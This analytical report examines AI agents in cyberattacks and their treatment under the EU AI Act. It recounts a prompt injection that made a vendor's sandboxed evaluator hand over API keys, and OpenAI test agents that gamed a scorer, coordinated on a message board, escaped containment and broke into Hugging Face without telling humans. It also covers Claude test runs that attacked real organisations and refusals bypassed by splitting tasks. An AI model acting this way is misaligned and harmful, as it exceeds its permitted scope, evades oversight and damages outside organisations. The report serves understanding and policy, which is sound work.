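The clearest prompt-injection case in Anthropic's September report involves a Russian-speaking criminal who had broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. In one of those intrusions, the criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The criminal then targeted an AI vendor that ran an automated evaluation system. The system worked in a sandbox but held live credentials, including the vendor's API keys for models from several developers. The criminal got malicious instructions into the sandbox, and the system handed over the credentials.

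The criminal used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated companies, with computing supplied by the vendor's own account. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days with similar techniques. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attacks succeeded. The stated goal of the attacks was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to get it failed.

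This criminal also had agents of their own, so the case combines diversion with delegation. The diversion gave them credentials they would otherwise have had to search the vendor's systems for. The same instructions would have gained them much less if whoever set up the sandbox had chosen to keep live keys out of it. Here a duty on the diverted agent's provider or deployer would fall on a company that can act on it, unlike a duty on someone who builds an agent for crime.

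Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, but the model receives both its user's requests and the material it reads as text, and may mistake one for the other. In a paper for Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak treat this as a problem of system design. They argue that the important questions are how much an agent can access, what records it leaves and whether its permissions can change as it moves between systems. The agent's builder and operator control most of these things.

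### Do agents favour attackers?

The argument that agents give attackers an advantage has three premises: attacks are getting cheaper to attempt, people are finding flaws faster, and fixes are lagging behind. Each is partly true, but together they don't show that attackers have an advantage over every defender.

The evidence is strongest for the fall in cost. An attack is financially worthwhile if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the gain from success and *C* is the cost of trying. Suppose a small company's data would bring in $20,000 and each attempt has a 1% chance of working. The expected gain of $200 wouldn't cover $2,000 of a skilled hacker's time, but it would cover the $85 that AISI paid for a long run with Opus 4.6. At a 1% chance of success, the *V* needed to break even falls from $200,000 to $8,500.

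Anthropic also concludes from its cases that agents reduce the cost of an attack and leave the payoff largely unchanged, so attackers can profit from targets that were once too small to be worth attacking. Stolen API keys reduce the cost further. But *C* also includes choosing victims, checking the agent's claims, collecting the money and risking arrest, and these costs haven't fallen as much. Inexpensive attempts can also all fail, as the thousands of password guesses at the Monterrey utility did.

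*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

That percentage is small, but the number of flaws that attackers exploit has roughly doubled along with the total. If attackers use 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that is about 1,400, whereas the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. Attackers may also start exploiting some of the newest flaws later. On the other hand, defenders know about recorded flaws. Many of the 100,000 may have gone unnoticed for years, and their owners can now fix them. The students' unpublished zero-days are more dangerous because they don't appear in any public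 count.

Whether the surge helps defenders depends on how quickly they fix the flaws they learn about. Few fixes have been recorded under Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave organisations that maintain critical software early access to a restricted model. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger didn't yet show, and a flaw that stays secret does no harm unless an attacker also finds it.

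Published fixes can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's work on Firefox showed, so delays in installing them matter. According to Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in devices at the edge of their networks. Attackers needed a median of five days to begin mass exploitation of flaws on CISA's list of known dangerous vulnerabilities. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but they suggest that many organisations were exposed for weeks even before the surge of 2026.

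*Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that two US senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, wrote to the director of national intelligence in November 2026 to warn that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. AI can write a patch quickly, but a hospital or a power company still has to check that installing it won't break anything.

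Attackers can also get in without exploiting a software flaw. In the same Verizon report, exploiting a vulnerability was the way in for 20% of breaches, so even instant patching would not have prevented most of the breaches. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, attackers relied heavily on stolen passwords and phishing.

Some security specialists think established controls can largely manage the danger. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, interviewed several of them, including Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne and Matt Hartman, a former CISA official. Hartman wants companies to monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents might soon take over the whole internet. Martin objected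 that Amodei hadn't explained how the swarm would get in, survive or escape the police.

These experts were mainly answering fears about agents that escape human control, so their arguments cover agents used by criminals less completely. Hartman's controls would have helped the AI vendor whose sandbox exposed its keys, but they wouldn't restrain a criminal's agent, because the criminal sets its permissions.

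The attacks themselves support their view better. Anthropic says none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, and at the Monterrey utility a changed password was enough. But the Russian operator's agents weakened one familiar defence. They checked whether security products recognised the malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Defenders who rely on recognising known malware may therefore gain less time from each new detection. Dragos concludes that prevention alone is no longer enough and that organisations also need to watch their industrial networks for intruders. Dragos sells that kind of monitoring, but its advice fits the evidence.

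Attackers therefore gain most against organisations that can't keep up with basic security. A large bank can pay people to install patches, watch its network and run agents against its own defences. Gaudette told the senators that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks effectively. Cheap agents give criminals more reason to attack these utilities.

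## Break-ins that no person ordered

An intrusion without instruction occurs when an AI agent, working on a permitted task, enters a computer system that no person told it to enter. Suppose the imaginary testing firm asks its agent to find a route to the clinics' patient records and lists the clinics' own servers as targets. The agent cannot get into those servers, but it finds a password for the company that hosts the clinics' booking site and uses it to enter that company's system. The employee who typed in the goal wanted the agent to break into only the clinics' servers.

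In misuse, by contrast, a person wants the break-in and uses the agent to carry it out, even if the agent chooses some of the details. Claude picked out the industrial server at the Monterrey water utility, but the attacker had already sent the agent into a network that neither had any right to enter. An agent diverted by prompt injection also carries out a person's wishes, though not its owner's.

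An AI agent can look for a way into a stranger's system even if its builders wrote no code that mentions the victim. An ordinary software fault can also expose data or overload someone else's server, but it does so without any such search.

A worm, or self-spreading program, enters computers that its author never picked individually. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) asked how that attack differed from the Morris worm of 1988, which he also called an experiment that escaped the lab. One difference is that Robert Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, even if he misjudged how fast it would spread, while OpenAI's staff wrote nothing aimed at Hugging Face. But they had told their agents to attack something, and they relied on a barrier to contain the attacks.

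### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which an agent gets software with a known vulnerability and has to build a working exploit and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet.

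Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another notes on an internal server. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on this message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

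OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR (an independent evaluator of AI models) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% found the board. Of 533 agents already active on it when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Most of these agents had already been looking for ways to cheat, so they weren't a typical sample.

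The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran for them. On 10 July one agent found login tokens for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next afternoon an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's computing clusters.

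They ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Along the way they used a computer rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user's account on another, unnamed service.

Hugging Face's customers lost little, given how much access the agents had. According to the company's later timeline, which Schneier quotes, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test or a similar one. They also read some operational records of search queries. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a release.

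Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the activity, and the company cut the agents off on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but does not identify the model. The company suspected either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. A victim who sees only the intrusion cannot tell whether a criminal ordered it.

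OpenAI heard about the attack from that statement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was safe. Two days later OpenAI's agents set off an alarm by attacking the company's research computers. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and realised that the attack might have come from their own test.

### What the agents were after

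Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found a slightly different motive. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. They therefore looked for information that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

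Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Around 60 were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues' account of the motives deserves more weight than Hugging Face's because they had the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motives from the agents' actions.

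The percentages are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying and the researchers had no time to check its work carefully. That model also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their findings.

On either account, the agents were cheating on a test and showed no sign of trying to damage Hugging Face or make money from it. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

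Their reasoning shows that they recognised the limits of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), even though the group was breaking into servers at the time.

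No agent told a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six agents that considered it. Some agents treated the message board as the authority to consult. Once on the board, agents also received assignments from other agents, so many of them did act on instructions, but not from a person.

### Claude's mistaken targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment from the testing company Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other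 and the machines were online.

| Model | Permitted task | What it did beyond the task | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Break into a fictional company | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional name | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Retrieve a flag from a fictional company | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software | The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used stolen credentials to go further into a security company's infrastructure |
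| An internal research model | Retrieve a flag from a fictional target | Scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet | Compromised one company's online application |

Anthropic discovered all three incidents itself, the earliest about three months after it happened. It managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

The Opus 4.7 incident is a borderline case under this definition, because Anthropic had ordered an attack on a simulated company with the same name as the real one, and the only mistake was attacking the wrong company. If an employee of the testing firm had mistyped an address, the firm would have ordered the break-in by accident. But nobody gave Claude the real company's address. Claude found the real site after it had trouble reaching the simulated one, and took it for the intended target.

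The models also differed in how they responded to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and continued each time. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

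Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from an evaluation by the same partner. It then ran a much larger search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and says it found no other cases as severe. According to SecurityWeek, the company is still most concerned about Mythos 5 and has commissioned METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks.

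Britain's AISI also found cases in its own testing, including one with Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet. AISI was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Because AISI ran the Mythos 5 test, a duty on Anthropic to secure its own test environments would not have prevented the incident.

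### Instructions, safeguards and unreleased models

Nobody told any of these agents to attack the organisations they broke into, but their instructions differed in ways that could affect who was at fault. OpenAI's agents disregarded instructions to use only the specified vulnerability. Anthropic's prompt put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and the company now thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

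All these agents had also been told to hack something, but OpenAI's records from May suggest that agents doing office work or scientific research can also try to get past a barrier when a task stalls. During training, an agent with a spreadsheet to complete couldn't open some linked files, so it tried unsuccessfully to break into an internal server to get internet access. Five days later another agent, looking for a missing protein database, used a Hugging Face user's exposed login token to search for it.

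Both companies had reduced the models' safeguards for testing, as AISI does. They had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they did not test this. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked Claude's actions.

After the incident, OpenAI found in a further experiment that using ChatGPT's normal scaffold and standing instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about OpenAI's own products, but less so about agents that other companies build on the same models, because the scaffold and instructions evidently have a large effect on whether an agent stays within bounds. A low average rate also offers limited protection when agents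 can share what they find, since one agent gave all the others the first Hugging Face logins.

The unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. It had no customers, so rules that apply only once a model is on the market would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the rest, is a commercial product, but OpenAI was running it in a form that customers can't buy. OpenAI was the model's provider, the agent's provider, the deployer and the user, so a duty on model makers that applied before release would have covered everyone responsible for the test.

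### Whether the companies could have foreseen it

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. But ExploitGym's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to persist. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

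OpenAI also had more direct warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no action at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After a server outage, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about |
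| 7 July | None | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the June alert, which staff had traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. OpenAI says that the leaders of its incident response, who had the authority to stop the tests, did not appreciate the board's significance in early July. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

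Critics think the cause was less unusual. The research firm Forrester blames reduced refusals and failed containment, and argues that agents will pursue authorised goals by unauthorised means when evaluators reward only the result. OpenAI itself calls this kind of cheating a long-standing problem, and found that the research model's training had sometimes rewarded it. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies before the attack. Most of these may not have been break-ins.

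OpenAI's critics have the stronger case. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in this test had attacked the network around them. They closed the routes they had found and restarted the test, although the agents had already shown that they could find new ones. The staff could hardly have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim, and the warnings they are known to have seen mostly concerned OpenAI's own systems.

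Anthropic had fewer warnings. It calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that people set up the test badly and the models mostly did what they were asked. That explanation fits the false information Anthropic gave Claude, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

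These incidents were preventable without predicting what Claude would do. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran a few hundred tests would probably never see one, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands should expect several.

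## How the EU AI Act classifies agents and their cyber risk

The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's mistaken intrusions led the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to question both companies under the EU AI Act. The Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. It has no category for agents, which were not yet in wide use when the Commission proposed it in 2021. An agent counts as an "AI system", and the model inside it usually counts as a "general-purpose AI model". The Act puts separate duties on the provider of each.

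The main official source on how the AI Act classifies agents is *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help site. In it, the Commission says that agents are "not a separate category of AI" and that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It also calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage", so an agent's provider can't treat the answer as a settled reading of the law.

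### One agent under two definitions

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments". The imaginary testing firm's agent does this when it reads a scan of a clinic server and chooses the next command. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents meet every part of the definition.

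Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's general answers on the Act, a model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The large AI developer therefore supplies the testing firm with a model, and the firm becomes the provider of an AI system when it adds its scaffold. If the firm instead used a narrow model that could only hack, its agent would still be an AI system but might contain no general-purpose model.

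Supervision follows the same split. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It gives the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole charge of most systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their model. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would oversee both OpenAI's Codex and the model inside it. If the testing firm's agent broke into a stranger's network, a national authority would be responsible for the agent and the AI Office for the model.

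The Omnibus also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of technology codes that certification bodies use when they apply for permission to assess high-risk systems. The entry creates no duties for agents or their makers.

### Why hacking agents are rarely high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and imposes transparency rules on some others. It leaves the rest almost alone. According to the European Commission, the estimate at the time of the proposal was that 85% of systems would face no requirements. The rules take effect in stages:

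| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models (models already on the market have until August 2027) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for uses in eight listed areas |
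| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk requirements were originally due from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Hacking is not a prohibited practice under the Act. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. "Vulnerabilities" here means a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, not flaws in software. An agent that tricked a clinic receptionist into giving up a password might break the ban on manipulation if it caused significant harm, but guessing the password would not break it.

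In the 2026 Omnibus, legislators added to the Act's list of bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider can break the law without intending such output if it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A similar ban could cover agents that foreseeably break into other people's computers, but the Omnibus does not include one.

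The transparency rules in Article 50 apply to agents that interact with people or generate content. In general, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. This requirement hardly matters for an agent that only exchanges data with servers, but it could cause problems for one that sends test phishing messages to a client's staff, because a label would spoil the test.

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Security testing is not one of them. Because classification under the annex depends on intended use, it doesn't cover an agent sold for testing clinics' networks, even if that agent could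 take over a power company's systems.

The critical infrastructure entry comes closest, but it covers only safety components used in running services such as water and electricity. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. An agent that a water utility installs permanently to find and repair weaknesses in its control systems would be harder to classify. The Omnibus treats a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that could stop the pumps by mistake might meet that test, but its provider could argue that it serves only cybersecurity.

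General-purpose agents may be high-risk for reasons unrelated to hacking. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer isn't enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A coding agent could therefore be high-risk because customers might use it to screen job applicants, but its ability to break into computers would not affect this classification.

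High-risk status brings the Act's strictest requirements for the people who build systems. They must manage risks throughout a system's life, keep logs and provide for human oversight. These requirements will apply to a recruitment agent from December 2027 but not to the testing firm's agent, although a log and a means of stopping it would be at least as useful there. The firm's main duties under the Act are to support its staff's understanding of AI and to follow the transparency rules where they apply.

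Other EU laws cover some of the gap. Nannini and colleagues place coding agents under Article 50 of the AI Act. If the agents' code goes into digital products, they also place them under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for such products. Happe and colleagues note that the EU's Dual-Use Regulation controls exports of intrusion software. None of these rules makes a security-testing agent a high-risk AI system.

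### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act addresses hacking more directly through its rules on models. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out the duties that follow from systemic risk and gives the Act's definition of it, a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", and it must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to public safety, security or society. A model that helps thousands of customers find and exploit flaws could fit this definition, though a single badly configured agent would fit it less easily.

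*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations on numbers).

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces computation. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token would cross the threshold at about 56 trillion tokens. Two models with similar hacking skills could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

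Training computation also does not measure the capability a scaffold adds. Booz Allen's attack harness changed Claude Sonnet 5's results without further training, so it did not change where the model stood relative to the threshold.

The Commission can make up for some of this by designating a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It weighs criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to", according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. The Commission's answer on agents adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

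An agent's abilities can help bring its underlying model under the stricter rules. But the Commission can designate only the model, so the resulting duties fall on the model's provider. If someone else publishes a powerful hacking scaffold, the Commission could at most reconsider whether to designate the models that people run in it.

### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice require

The provider of a model with systemic risk has four additional duties under Article 55:

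- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which testers try to make it do harm
- to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level"
- to track and report serious incidents
- to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The last of these protects the model from thieves but does not require the provider to protect other people's computers from the model. Preventing theft still reduces misuse, because someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that attackers could hijack agents working inside an AI company and use them as trusted insiders to steal its models. The agents that took control of an OpenAI server in July 2026 showed that an agent can gain that kind of access, although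 they were not working for a thief.

Only the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks requires a provider to consider what its model could do to outsiders. The article doesn't specify how. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

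1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that its model may pose. It must always consider cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
2. It works through scenarios in which each risk could cause harm and estimates how much.
3. It tests the model, with independent evaluators playing a part. The tests have to bring out what the model can do in practice, including with tools and a scaffold.
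4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. It uses tiers linked to the model's capabilities and adds a safety margin for weak tests and future improvements.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
6. It keeps watching for problems after release.

The Code describes cyber offence as the risk that a model will enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks by making them possible for less skilled people or by increasing their impact. This covers both uplift and autonomous capability, so results from a cyber range would not be enough on their own.

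Testing with tools and scaffolds is the Code's most useful requirement for agents, because both can greatly change a model's results. The Commission's answer on agents also cites parts of the Code on autonomous capabilities and agentic use. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Code covers models' capacity to learn new tasks and to collude with other AI systems. Collusion was still a rather theoretical concern when the Code appeared. A year later, OpenAI's agents began sharing stolen logins on a message board.

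The Code can't remove uncertainty about scaffolds that the developer has never seen. Many of the safeguards it recommends also suit chatbots better than agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that filters and refusals work best when misuse is a single harmful request, and much less well when harm builds up over a long series of actions. The spying campaign of 2025 supports this argument, because its operators got past Claude's refusals partly by splitting attacks into tasks that looked harmless. Outside evaluations at fixed intervals can also miss misuse that develops between them. But the Code also requires monitoring after release, and Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign through monitoring.

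Signatories may use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but the Commission may disagree. The Omnibus explains that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators assume a signatory complies. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code does create this presumption, but the text of activeMind.legal's *Article 55* supports the Omnibus, since it attaches the presumption to formal European standards. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

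Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer had signed. Article 55 of the AI Act also binds non-signatories that place a model with systemic risk on the EU market. This matters because the open-weight models nearest to the frontier in hacking come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

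### What the Commission has done since August 2026

No one could enforce the duties on model providers during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

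The Commission has far fewer people than the companies it supervises. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people worked in the AI Office's evaluation unit when the enforcement powers began. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but sets no figure.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was a "simple request". Under the parallel rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but faces a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

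In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that AI companies should "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his warning that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information, as Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), adds that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the Hugging Face attack and Claude's access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how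 models are used". Both companies have signed the Code, which covers all three subjects.

As far as is known, the Commission has only questioned the two companies. To fine them, it would have to show that the Act applied to what they did. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this. The timing also complicates a fine, because the Hugging Face attack took place about three weeks before the enforcement powers began, although the duties themselves had applied for almost a year.

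### Whether the Act covers models under test

The Act's research exemptions give the companies their most obvious defence. Article 2(6) exempts AI made and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's experimental hacking agent could qualify, but a company would struggle to use this exemption for a model it plans to sell, because research would not be its sole purpose.

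Article 2(8) is broader and exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Article 3(63) has a matching exception, so a model still in development may not count as a general-purpose AI model. According to the recital behind these exemptions, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they cover work on commercial products as well as pure science. A developer can therefore test a dangerous model's hacking ability for months before release without yet owing the Act's duties for it. Other EU laws still apply during the tests.

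The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission might argue that OpenAI lost the exemption because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were acting in the real world, but this argument looks weak. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had planned a closed test. If a laboratory test became a real-world test whenever a barrier failed, the exemption would depend on events that the company neither chose nor knew about.

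The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the attacking agents. OpenAI already sold that model, and Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model reaches the market. The duty to assess systemic risks also extends to risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, and running the model on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards is plausibly a use. OpenAI could answer that the tested version was a separate, unreleased model, and the Act doesn't clearly define when a variant becomes a new model. The same reasoning applies to any Claude model that Anthropic had released in the EU before it ran its tests.

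The research model behind the other 95% or so of the agents is harder to bring under the Act, because OpenAI never meant to release it. But under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a model that a company uses only internally still counts as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) goes further for models with systemic risk. If a provider builds such a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, purely internal use does not exempt it.

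This could cover an unreleased model that a developer's staff in the EU use every day to write code for its products. The case is weaker for a model that a company only tests, because the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, or for the company's own use, in the EU and for its intended purpose. OpenAI could argue that a capture-the-flag test examines the model and isn't its intended use, and that any tests it ran outside the EU don't count anyway. On the present text, OpenAI probably has the stronger argument.

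## Where duties on model makers fail to reach deployed agents

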